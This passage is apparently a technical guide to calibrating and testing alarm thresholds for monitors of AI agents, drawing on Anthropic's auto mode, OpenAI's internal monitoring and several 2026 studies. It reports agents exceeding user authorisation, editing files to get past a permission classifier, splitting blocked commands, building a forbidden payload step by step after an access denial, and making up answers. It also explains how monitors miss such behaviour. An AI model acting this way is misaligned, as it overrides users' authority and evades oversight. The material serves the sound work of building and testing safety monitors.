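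It is often better to remove the predictable part of the scores before adding them up. The company can estimate a separate mean for each hour of the day and type of action, then predict each deviation from the previous one and add up only the remainders. If scores usually change over the course of a task, a separate threshold for each step may help, as Schirmer and colleagues suggest. A baseline that adapts to recent readings would also remove the effect of the busy afternoon, but it could hide the logging fault, as with the memory leak.

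## Following an alarm with a second check

An alarm doesn't have to go straight to a person. The server company could lower its threshold to catch more failures, then have a slower and more careful check dismiss most of the extra false alarms. The careful check runs only on tasks that have already set off an alarm, so the company can afford one that would be too expensive for all 2,000 tasks a day. (The company's figures are again invented. For its ordinary ten-action tasks, it goes back to the monitor that counts deviations in both directions.)

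### How the error rates combine

Suppose an alarm reaches a reviewer only if both checks raise it. Let F₁ be the false alarm rate of the first check, and F₂ the share of its false alarms that the second check confirms. The combined false alarm rate is

F = F₁ × F₂.

Misses accumulate, because either check can let a failure through. If M₁ is the miss rate of the first check and M₂ the share of its correct alarms that the second check dismisses, the combined miss rate is

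M = M₁ + (1 − M₁) × M₂.

If the two checks make independent errors, F₂ and M₂ are simply the second check's error rates on tasks in general.

The company's second check is a language model that reads the user's request, the agent's commands and the list of changed files. In a test on all kinds of tasks, it flagged 10% of healthy tasks and 95% of failures. Alone, it would raise about 200 false alarms a day, five times what the reviewers can handle. But with the load monitor's threshold at 2.29 points, only 20% of healthy tasks go to the language model, and it flags a tenth of those. The reviewers then see 2% of healthy tasks, which is exactly their budget. The load monitor catches 95.6% of failures at this threshold, so the two together catch 95.6% × 95%, or 91%. The load monitor alone, at 3.09 points, catches 82% with the same number of false alarms.

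The two checks may also go wrong on the same tasks. A nightly backup, for example, raises the load and creates hundreds of files, so both the load monitor and the language model may flag it. The language model then confirms more than 10% of the false alarms it receives, and the company has to raise the load monitor's threshold to stay within its budget:

| False alarms that the language model confirms | Load threshold for a 2% budget | Healthy tasks sent to the language model each day | Failures caught by both |
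|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 2.29 points | 399 | 91% |
| 30% | 2.70 points | 133 | 86% |
| 50% | 2.87 points | 80 | 83% |
| 100% | 3.09 points | 40 | 78% |

If the language model confirms half of the false alarms, the gain over the load monitor alone almost disappears. If it confirms all of them, the company is worse off than without the second check, because the model still dismisses 5% of the real failures.

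Overlapping misses, on the other hand, do no harm when both checks must agree to raise an alarm. If the language model would dismiss mostly failures that the load monitor also misses, the combined miss rate falls from 9% towards 5%. If either check can raise an alarm alone, false alarms from both add up. The miss rates then multiply only when the misses are independent, so overlapping misses become the main concern.

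Anthropic's test of planted dangerous commands shows such an overlap. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, so both allowed 110 of the 1,053 commands. If their errors were independent, both would have allowed about 100. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed (6 of 116), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. A person who reviewed only what auto mode allowed would therefore catch a smaller share than the overall rate suggests.

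Requiring both checks to agree also means ignoring a huge load deviation whenever the language model finds nothing wrong. The company could instead apply the cost rule to the combined evidence, reviewing an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 50. If the two checks' errors are independent, a confirmation from the language model multiplies the load monitor's ratio by 9.5 (95% / 10%), and a dismissal divides it by 18 (90% / 5%). The company would then review confirmed alarms at 2.59 points or more and dismissed ones at 3.87 points or more. That would catch about 90% of failures with 21 false alarms a day. The load monitor alone, at its best threshold of 3.15 points, catches 80% with 32 false alarms a day.

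### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, released as a research preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), also follows an alarm with a stricter second check. Its classifier is told to lean towards blocking and first gives a one-word answer. If that answer is to block, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons step by step before giving the final answer.

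Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company. In the overeager actions, the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
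| Misses, synthetic data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage therefore dismisses about 95% of the false alarms it receives, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions and 4% of those on data theft. The rates in the overeager-actions row are rough because it covers only 52 actions. It is also unclear how Anthropic arrived at 6.6%, since three misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%.

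Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. It prevents 8.1 false alarms for every 100 healthy actions and adds 10.4 misses for every 100 overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the second stage would be worthwhile unless a miss were more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 100 were overeager, that limit would drop to about 77 times.

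In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

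Better reasoning can't fix some errors because both stages lack the same information. They read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. However, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Adding the missing text made the classifier worse on the overeager actions, possibly because the agent's account of its work influenced the verdict. Showing the classifier only the agent's tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

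### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". They wrote 128 requests about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. For each request, they listed in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes:

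| | Unauthorised changes | Missed | Authorised changes | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Changes checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits allowed without a check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The bottom row reflects the design of auto mode, which lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a classifier check because developers can review and undo such edits later. In the test, the project folder also contained the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited these files instead. The classifier never received 36% of the unauthorised changes, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them.

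The 81% miss rate includes file edits that bypass the classifier, so the 70.3% in the middle row is a closer comparison with Anthropic's 17%. The remaining gap reflects different kinds of failure. Ji and colleagues deliberately gave authorised and unauthorised items similar names, so that the user's job and someone else's could differ by a single letter. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out failures that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. The 17% comes from this small, selected set, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Both miss rates are averages over the failures in their tests, and neither test shows how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

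The stress test was limited to one agent model, simulated tools and one run per request. A language model decided which changes were authorised, and it agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled changes. The false alarm rate is also somewhat inflated, because the agent sometimes split a blocked command into several parts and each part was blocked too.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the classifier would need information about the environment, such as who owns a job, to check authorisation properly. Anthropic has since added some of this information. The classifier now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public before an upload. Anthropic made these and other changes after the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. On attacks that Anthropic had never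 had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

A second check can also look at what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several ways of approving a coding agent's commands in a system that can roll back a blocked command and return the reason to the agent. The company could run a risky server command on a copy of the machine and give the language model a list of the changed files. The model would then be less likely to make the same mistakes as a check that reads only the command.

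### Fixed rules and an AI judge

Some second checks need no threshold. Dubey compared his CUSUM monitor with fixed rules on the same runs. One rule recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another checks that the agent made every tool call the task required.

| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 healthy runs |
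| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the rules after looking at failures from the same set-up, so this comparison favours them. He therefore collected 120 new runs and applied the rules unchanged. The recalculated total caught 54% of the failures, and both rules together caught 93%, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. A separate rule checks whether each tool result is in a format the tool can produce. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, usually within one step.

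These rules work because a program can recalculate the tasks' answers and the necessary steps are known. They can't detect a wrong value that looks plausible. If a faulty meter on the servers reports a load of 62 points instead of 82, the reading has the correct format and every total based on it adds up. Only an independent measurement would expose the error. Like postconditions, the rules also cover only what someone thought to write down. The format rule, for example, caught none of the runs in which the agent drifted from its goal.

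A language model can judge cases that no fixed rule covers, but its error rates need measuring too. Dubey first simulated a system in which a lightweight monitor decides when to call an AI judge, assuming the judge would detect 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 2%. The system achieved 82% of the detection that judging every step would, with about 8% of the calls. Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. With these rates in the simulation, the 82% fell to 43%, although the reduction in calls remained.

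The judge and the monitor also missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught every case with corrupted context. If an alarm required both, the system would catch at most 18% of the corrupted-context cases, because the judge would reject most of the monitor's correct alarms. For failures like these, either one should be able to raise an alarm alone, and the operator has to accept false alarms from both.

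### Matching the threshold to the response

Under the cost rule, a more disruptive response needs a higher threshold. This table gives the thresholds for four responses on the servers, with $2,000 for a miss as before:

| Response | Cost if the action is healthy | Threshold | Healthy actions affected each day | Failures that trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the language model | $0.20 | 2.00 points | 910 | 98% |
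| Pause the agent briefly | $2 | 2.58 points | 200 | 92% |
| Ask a reviewer | $20 | 3.15 points | 32 | 80% |
| Stop the task | $200 | 3.73 points | 4 | 61% |

Logging costs so little that the company can record every score, which also gives it the data to set new thresholds later. The table assumes that each response is used alone and prevents the whole loss. A brief pause prevents nothing unless the task is checked during it, so the company should combine it with a check by the language model. All four responses come after the load has changed, so actions that are hard to undo still need a check beforehand.

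Auto mode usually responds to an alarm by blocking the action, telling the agent why and letting it look for a safer way. A false alarm then leads to a retry instead of ending the session. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the agent does nothing wrong would take about 5,000 tool calls on average to reach 20 blocks. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying a legitimate command may trigger the same false alarm each time.

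Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, an agent that tried three versions would succeed 43% of the time before the limit stopped it. Anthropic therefore instructs the agent not to look for a way around a block. The classifier should never approve the worst actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

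In the stress test, the classifier blocked more unauthorised changes when a request concerned production systems instead of development ones (25% instead of 12%), but it also blocked more authorised changes (35% instead of 9%). Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky but authorised actions instead of blocking them. Such questions would have to be rare, because people stop reading them carefully when they are frequent.

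Another response is to undo some of the agent's work and let it try again. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Rerunning them from there fixed 16%, and telling the agent which rule it had broken raised this to 45%. Across all 120 runs, the share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%. The rules had raised no false alarms, so the retries harmed no correct runs.

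OpenAI matches its response to the severity of what its monitor finds. A language model reads the full record of each internal coding session, including the agent's private reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The model assigns a category and a severity level, and people investigate the suspicious cases. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to examine each one. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

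These counts don't provide an error rate. Tarre's report does not give the share of alerts that were false, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. The monitor did flag every case that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. After an "Access is denied" error, one agent built a forbidden payload in small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. A monitor that scores each action alone could easily miss this.

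A review after the session can't prevent damage during it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a more immediate response. During limited internal use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed and suspended access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that follows the whole run as it happens. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

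## Testing the threshold and keeping it valid

The server company chose its threshold of 3.09 points to suit the calibration tasks, so those tasks can't show how well the threshold works. For that, it needs tasks that played no part in building the monitor or setting the threshold. (The company's figures are again invented.)

### Testing a locked threshold

Before the test, the company fixes the score, the threshold, how to treat ties and what counts as one task. It then runs the monitor once on the test tasks. If it changes the threshold after seeing the result, those tasks have become calibration tasks and it needs new test tasks. Gao guarded against this by storing a digital fingerprint of each threshold before he used the test data. He also kept runs that had crashed, because repeating them could have changed the mix of cases.

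The company can measure its false alarm rate quickly. Half a day's work includes about 1,000 healthy tasks, and if 20 of them set off an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Only two tasks fail in the same half day, far too few to estimate a miss rate.

Published miss rates often rest on few cases too. Anthropic's figure of 17% for auto mode corresponds to 9 misses in 52 overeager actions. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends the Wilson method for such proportions. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

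(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 9 misses in 52, this gives 9.4% to 29.7%. NIST also describes an exact method for small samples. Its lower limit is the miss rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 9 or more misses, and its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 9 or fewer. These limits are 8.2% and 30.3%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about one in twelve to almost one in three.

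If a test of n failures finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no misses when the miss rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. A monitor that catches all 52 failures in a test could still have a miss rate of up to 5.6%, using the exact formula.

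The rule also applies to false alarms. Dubey's fixed rules raised no alarms on 63 healthy runs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 4.6%. A 4.6% rate would mean more than 90 false alarms a day on the company's servers. His format rule raised none on 1,825 healthy runs, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.16%, or three a day.

### Looking for missed failures

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms. Reviewers examine every alarm, so they find the false ones, but a missed failure is hidden among thousands of healthy tasks that raised no alarm and that nobody reviews. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation*, a 2023 paper from the self-driving company Waymo, describes the same difficulty with rare safety events on the road. Waymo sets its detection software to catch nearly everything and has people review what it flags. To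 keep its analysis of that review simple, the paper assumes that the software misses nothing.

The company could have people check tasks at random. At a base rate of 1 in 500, finding 52 failures would take about 26,000 reviews, or 650 days at 40 reviews a day. Since reviewers already examine the alarms, it makes more sense to sample only the tasks without one, but failures are even rarer among those. At a threshold of 3.09 points, the monitor misses about 0.7 failures a day among 1,957 tasks without an alarm, so reviewers would find about one failure per 2,700 reviews.

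Suppose that in a month the monitor raises 98 correct alarms and leaves 58,700 tasks without an alarm. Reviewers check a random 5,400 of the tasks without an alarm and find 2 failures. This takes more than four months of the reviewers' time. Scaling up gives an estimate of 58,700 × 2/5,400, or about 22 missed failures, so the estimated miss rate is 22/(22 + 98) = 18%. This happens to match the true rate, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 44%.

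A small sample without any failures is even less informative. If reviewers check 1,000 tasks and find no failures, up to 0.3% of the unalarmed tasks could still be failures. That would be almost 6 missed failures a day, compared with the 3.3 the monitor catches, so the company couldn't rule out a miss rate of 64%. All these estimates also assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they overlook some, the true miss rate is higher.

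Stratified sampling gets more from the same number of reviews. The company sorts the unalarmed tasks into groups by how suspicious they look and reviews a random sample from each. If group j contains N_j tasks, and reviewers check n_j of them and find k_j failures, then

estimated misses = Σ N_j × k_j / n_j.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how much forbidden content a platform fails to remove. A poor classifier can make the sorting less useful, but it can't bias the estimate, because a person makes the final judgement on every sampled item. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples the most suspicious items within each group more often.

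On the servers, the company could put tasks with a highest score between 2.29 and 3.09 points in one group and the rest in another. The first group has 18% of the unalarmed tasks but more than three quarters of the missed failures. Dividing the 5,400 reviews equally between the groups gives an estimate as precise as one from about 8,000 random reviews. Grouping tasks by the language model's verdict instead matches about 19,000 random reviews, provided that its errors are independent of the load monitor's. The estimate can still change sharply, because each failure found among the tasks that the language model classified as healthy would count as about 20 failures.

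Even this may not find enough failures. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people reviewed up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged agent transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers wanted 100 confirmed violations but found that number hard to reach, and their confidence intervals for the detection rate were wide.

### A high AUROC with no detections

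Gao's tests on AgentDojo show how much testing a threshold can add to what an AUROC measures. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the text that tools return to an agent. Gao's monitors score the agent's next request to predict whether the agent will go on to carry out the hidden instruction. Some monitors read activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The agent, a small Qwen model, attempted each case up to ten times.

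Gao set thresholds from 100 healthy calibration cases, using a 95% bound, and tested them on 82 new cases. Of these, 75 included at least one safe attempt, 38 included at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 included both.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% budget | Unsafe cases caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Unsafe cases caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over the request | 0% | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 |
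| Activations at the end of the request | 0% | 2 of 38 | 18.7% | 20 of 38 |
| Visible text | 2.7% | 2 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Visible text and final activations | 0% | 1 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |

The monitor in the first row had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught nothing at the 5% setting, because no unsafe attempt scored above the threshold. Its AUROC compares single attempts, and a few safe attempts with very high scores hardly affect it, but they determine the threshold. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% budget, the bound sets the threshold at the second-highest case score, and each case's score is the highest among its safe attempts.

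The other three monitors had a different problem at the 10% setting. Their thresholds were the fifth-highest calibration score, which a new healthy case should exceed about 5% of the time. The expected number of false alarms in 75 cases was therefore about 4, but the monitor in the second row raised 14. Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur with a probability of 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets contained different user tasks, but he doesn't establish which difference mattered. At the 5% setting, every correct alarm from the three monitors, and both false alarms from the text monitor, came from tasks in the messaging program Slack.

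The study is small. Gao had decided in advance that he needed 40 unsafe cases but got 38, so he labels the result as insufficiently supported. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 8%. But the 95% interval for 14 false alarms in 75 cases is 10.6% to 29.3%, which is entirely above the budget. All the AgentDojo results come from one agent model and one type of attack.

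The rates in the table also depend on Gao's use of ten attempts at each case. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set new thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, and its false alarm rate at the 10% setting was 9%. A company whose agent tries each task once should therefore not expect the rates in the table. On two other datasets, which consist of single prompts, Gao's combined monitors kept false alarms within both limits and caught between 64% and 78% of the cases they were meant to detect.

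### Thresholds that don't transfer

Other tests have found the same gap between calibration and use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Thresholds were set to give a 5% false alarm rate on 200 curated harmless prompts, but the rate on real users' prompts was higher than 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. With only 200 prompts for calibration, a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most combinations exceeded that too. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better when applied to another such collection.

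The rule of three gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate only for tasks of the same kind as those used in calibration. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a monitor based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 calibration tasks for either of two models, which would suggest a false alarm rate of at most 1.6%. On new legitimate tasks, it raised alarms on 7.8% of replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents had changed, so the test can't separate their effects.

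Dubey tested what happens when the agent's model changes. He calibrated his CUSUM monitor on runs by a Qwen model, then used it on a Llama model of similar size with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After he recalibrated the monitor on the Llama model's own healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885, so the failures had been detectable before recalibration too.

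A new threshold alone could not have raised the AUROC. Dubey's recalibration also refitted the part of the monitor that predicts healthy steps, and this refit takes less than two seconds. Transferring the monitor from the Qwen model to a smaller one in the same family also gave a chance-level AUROC, but there the recalibrated monitor reached only 0.556. The smaller model's failures may be hard to detect.

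### Failures that nobody planted

A test with planted failures can also overstate how well a monitor works. Dubey planted no failures in the 30 runs with more random sampling, but eleven of them failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, made up a count in three, and mixed in unsupported information in one. With its original calibration, the monitoring caught one of the three made-up counts. Across all the natural failures, the AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failures usually scored lower than healthy runs.

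One reason may be that an agent which quietly stops gives the monitor nothing surprising to measure. A five-line program that checks whether the last step contains an answer caught all seven of those runs without a false alarm. The result for made-up counts is very weak evidence, since the 95% interval for one out of three is 1% to 91%. Dubey did 55 more runs to try to settle the question, and required at least 10 made-up answers to draw a conclusion. He got 2, so he made no claim about detection.

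The change in randomness complicates the comparison, because nobody had calibrated the monitor for the new setting. Still, the company should report separate detection rates for planted and natural failures, and add every natural failure it finds to the test set.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

If conditions change constantly, the company could let the threshold follow them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that does this with one number. Let α be the target alarm rate and α_t the working rate at task t. The threshold is the score that a share α_t of recent tasks exceeded. After each task, the method sets

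α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the task set off an alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size.

Suppose the company's target is 2% and γ is 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. After an alarm, the working rate becomes 0.02 + 0.005 × (0.02 − 1) = 0.0151, and the threshold rises from 3.09 points to 3.17. After a task without an alarm, the working rate rises by only 0.0001, so 49 such tasks offset one alarm. The working rate therefore stays level on average when one task in 50 sets off an alarm, which matches the 2% target.

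A larger step size follows changes faster but makes the threshold jump around more. Gibbs and Candès tried the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target error rate of 10%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one kept the error rate near the target. They show results for four of the twelve shares, chosen because the fixed setting had clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

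They also prove that after T tasks the observed alarm rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting value. For the company, this is 197/T. After one day of 2,000 tasks, the alarm rate could be almost 10 percentage points from the target, and after ten days about 1 point. The proof needs no assumption about the data. In return, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the guarantee is weaker than the usual one and holds only on average over the whole stream.

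### Prediction error and disagreement

Adaptation can only work if the score responds when the simulator is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compared several such signals in robots with a safety filter, which replaces a planned action with a safer one if a learned world model predicts danger. One filter relied on disagreement among several models, while Cao and Bansal's own used the observed prediction error.

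In one simulation, a car drove into a slippery zone that increased its speed by half. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without such a zone. The models' disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, because they all made the same wrong prediction, and it stayed below its alarm level until the car crashed. The observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and a filter using that error steered the car away from the obstacle.

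Results were more mixed when a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin, in tests that replayed recorded movements. When the throw was unusually forceful, the disagreement filter also prevented many failures, because the action was unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived late, each image looked normal, and Cao and Bansal's filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. This contrast helps to explain why Ward and colleagues found uncertainty a slightly better signal than prediction error in their cable-plugging test. Disagreement is useful when a situation looks unfamiliar, and prediction error is useful when a situation looks familiar but turns out differently, so a company with several simulators could monitor both.

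In a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the more cautious disagreement filter had the fewest failures once the conditions changed, but it often stalled and left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks in those conditions, but it can respond to an error only after the error occurs, and its statistical guarantee is loose. With the simulation's settings and a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the expected range on at most 47% of steps.

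Their filter uses the update rule of Gibbs and Candès. After large errors, the rule widens the range of states that the filter treats as possible. This makes the filter more cautious, because it searches for the most dangerous state in that range. In the server monitor, the same rule has the opposite effect, since it raises the threshold after an alarm and makes the monitor more tolerant.

### How a threshold learns to accept a fault

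That tolerance is dangerous because the method counts alarms, whether or not they are false. Suppose a broken update makes task after task fail and each one sets off an alarm:

| Alarms in a row | Working rate α_t | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 3.09 points |
| 1 | 1.51% | 3.17 points |
| 2 | 1.02% | 3.28 points |
| 3 | 0.53% | 3.46 points |
| 4 | 0.04% | 4.11 points |
| 5 | −0.45% | None |

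After the fifth alarm, the working rate is negative, so the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor raises no alarms for the next 45 tasks, however badly they go. The guarantee would still hold even if every task failed, because it covers only how often alarms occur, which is on about 2% of tasks in the long run.

A slow fault is harder to notice. Suppose a memory leak adds 0.1 points to every load deviation each day. The threshold rises with it and reaches about 6.9 points after 40 days, when every server carries 4 points of extra load. Reviewers still receive their usual 40 or so alarms a day throughout, so they can't detect the leak from the number of alarms.

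One safeguard is to update the threshold only after confirmed false alarms and tasks that raised no alarm, and to leave confirmed failures out of the record of recent scores. This solves the problem of the broken update if reviewers are quick enough, but not the problem of the leak, because each deviation looks harmless on its own and reviewers will dismiss the alarms as false.

The company therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on the threshold. At a ceiling of 3.5 points, the monitor still catches 69% of failures. The leak would raise the threshold by 0.6 points to reach that ceiling in about six days, and false alarms would then start to exceed the budget. The company should investigate whenever the threshold reaches the ceiling. Cao and Bansal also cap their range, at a level taken from recorded runs, but their cap prevents excessive caution.

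The company can also keep a second monitor with a fixed baseline. A CUSUM that compares current deviations with those from the original calibration set would detect the leak even while the adaptive threshold was adjusting to it. A person would still have to decide whether a lasting shift is harmless.

### When to recalibrate

Changes to the agent's model are the clearest reason to recalibrate, but some matter more than others. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple monitors on the activations of two small language models, then updated the models without changing the monitors. Across 2,520 combinations, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, which trains the model further. Monitors for personal information were the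 most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of cases across all updates. Monitors that separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes were the least fragile, at 8%.

In a separate test of repairs, realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 monitors that needed it, without any new labels. Duan recommends rechecking a monitor after every fine-tuning. Even a monitor that keeps its AUROC may need a new threshold, because all its scores can shift together without changing their order.

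The same applies when the company replaces the model that produces the scores. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied by more than a factor of three across the models.

Changes in the work also matter, though the effect may be small. In one simulation, Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated an engine monitor on one pattern of prediction errors and used it on another. False alarms averaged 4.0%, within the 5% budget, but one repetition reached 6.1%.

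| Event | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| New agent model, fine-tuning, or changes to its instructions, randomness setting or tools | Refit any model of healthy behaviour, set a new threshold, and collect new failures for testing |
| New simulator or scoring model | Set a new threshold and replay recorded failures |
| New kinds of task or new servers | Add them to the calibration set and set a new threshold |
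| Fewer than 21 or more than 59 false alarms in a day | Look for a fault first, and recalibrate only if there is none |
| Adaptive threshold at its ceiling | Look for a fault first |

The limits of 21 and 59 are three standard deviations either side of the usual 40, if tasks are independent. If false alarms cluster on busy days, the limits would need to be wider. A drop in the detection rate takes longer to notice. If the rate fell from 82% to 50%, correct alarms would fall from 3.3 to 2 a day, and it would take about two and a half weeks to distinguish this from chance. Fewer correct alarms might also mean that the agent was failing less often.

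Replaying old failures shows whether an update has broken something that used to work. *STRAL* (2026) studied a system that screens security alerts and learns from new labels. In one comparison, its updates gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328 that the original system had made. A stricter version accepted an update only after checking it for lost detections. On the full stream of 8.45 million events, it accepted 1 of 511 proposed updates and gained 1,935 detections without losing any. However, it needed 25,550 labels instead of 2,000. Replay is less useful after the agent changes, because the recorded failures came from the old agent.

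Until the company has collected enough new healthy tasks, people can approve the riskiest actions.

### What to record

None of this is possible if the company has kept only the threshold. Gao lists eight things that define what a monitor's result means: what it predicts, what information it sees, which cases must not appear in both calibration and test sets, when it gives its score, what counts as one unit, what it was compared with, how its threshold was set, and what it costs. For the server monitor, the record might look like this:

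| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Overload lasting more than three actions, or any change outside the request |
| Unit | One task, including retries |
| Score | Highest absolute load deviation, available after each action |
| Versions | Agent model and settings, tools, simulator, server software |
| Calibration set | 1,000 healthy tasks, with dates and method of selection |
| Threshold rule | Conformal risk control, 2% budget, 20th-highest score, alarm only above it |
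| Test result | Number of false alarms and healthy tasks, number of misses and failures, with intervals |
| Costs | $20 for a false alarm, $2,000 for a miss |

The company should store counts as well as percentages, because 17% of 5,200 is a much more reliable estimate than 17% of 52. It should also save each task's score, the threshold in force at the time, and the reviewer's verdict if there is one. With these records, it can work out how many alarms a different threshold would have raised last month, and draw its random samples of tasks that raised no alarm. If the threshold adapts, the company should record each change and the alarm that caused it, so that it can trace when a slow fault began.
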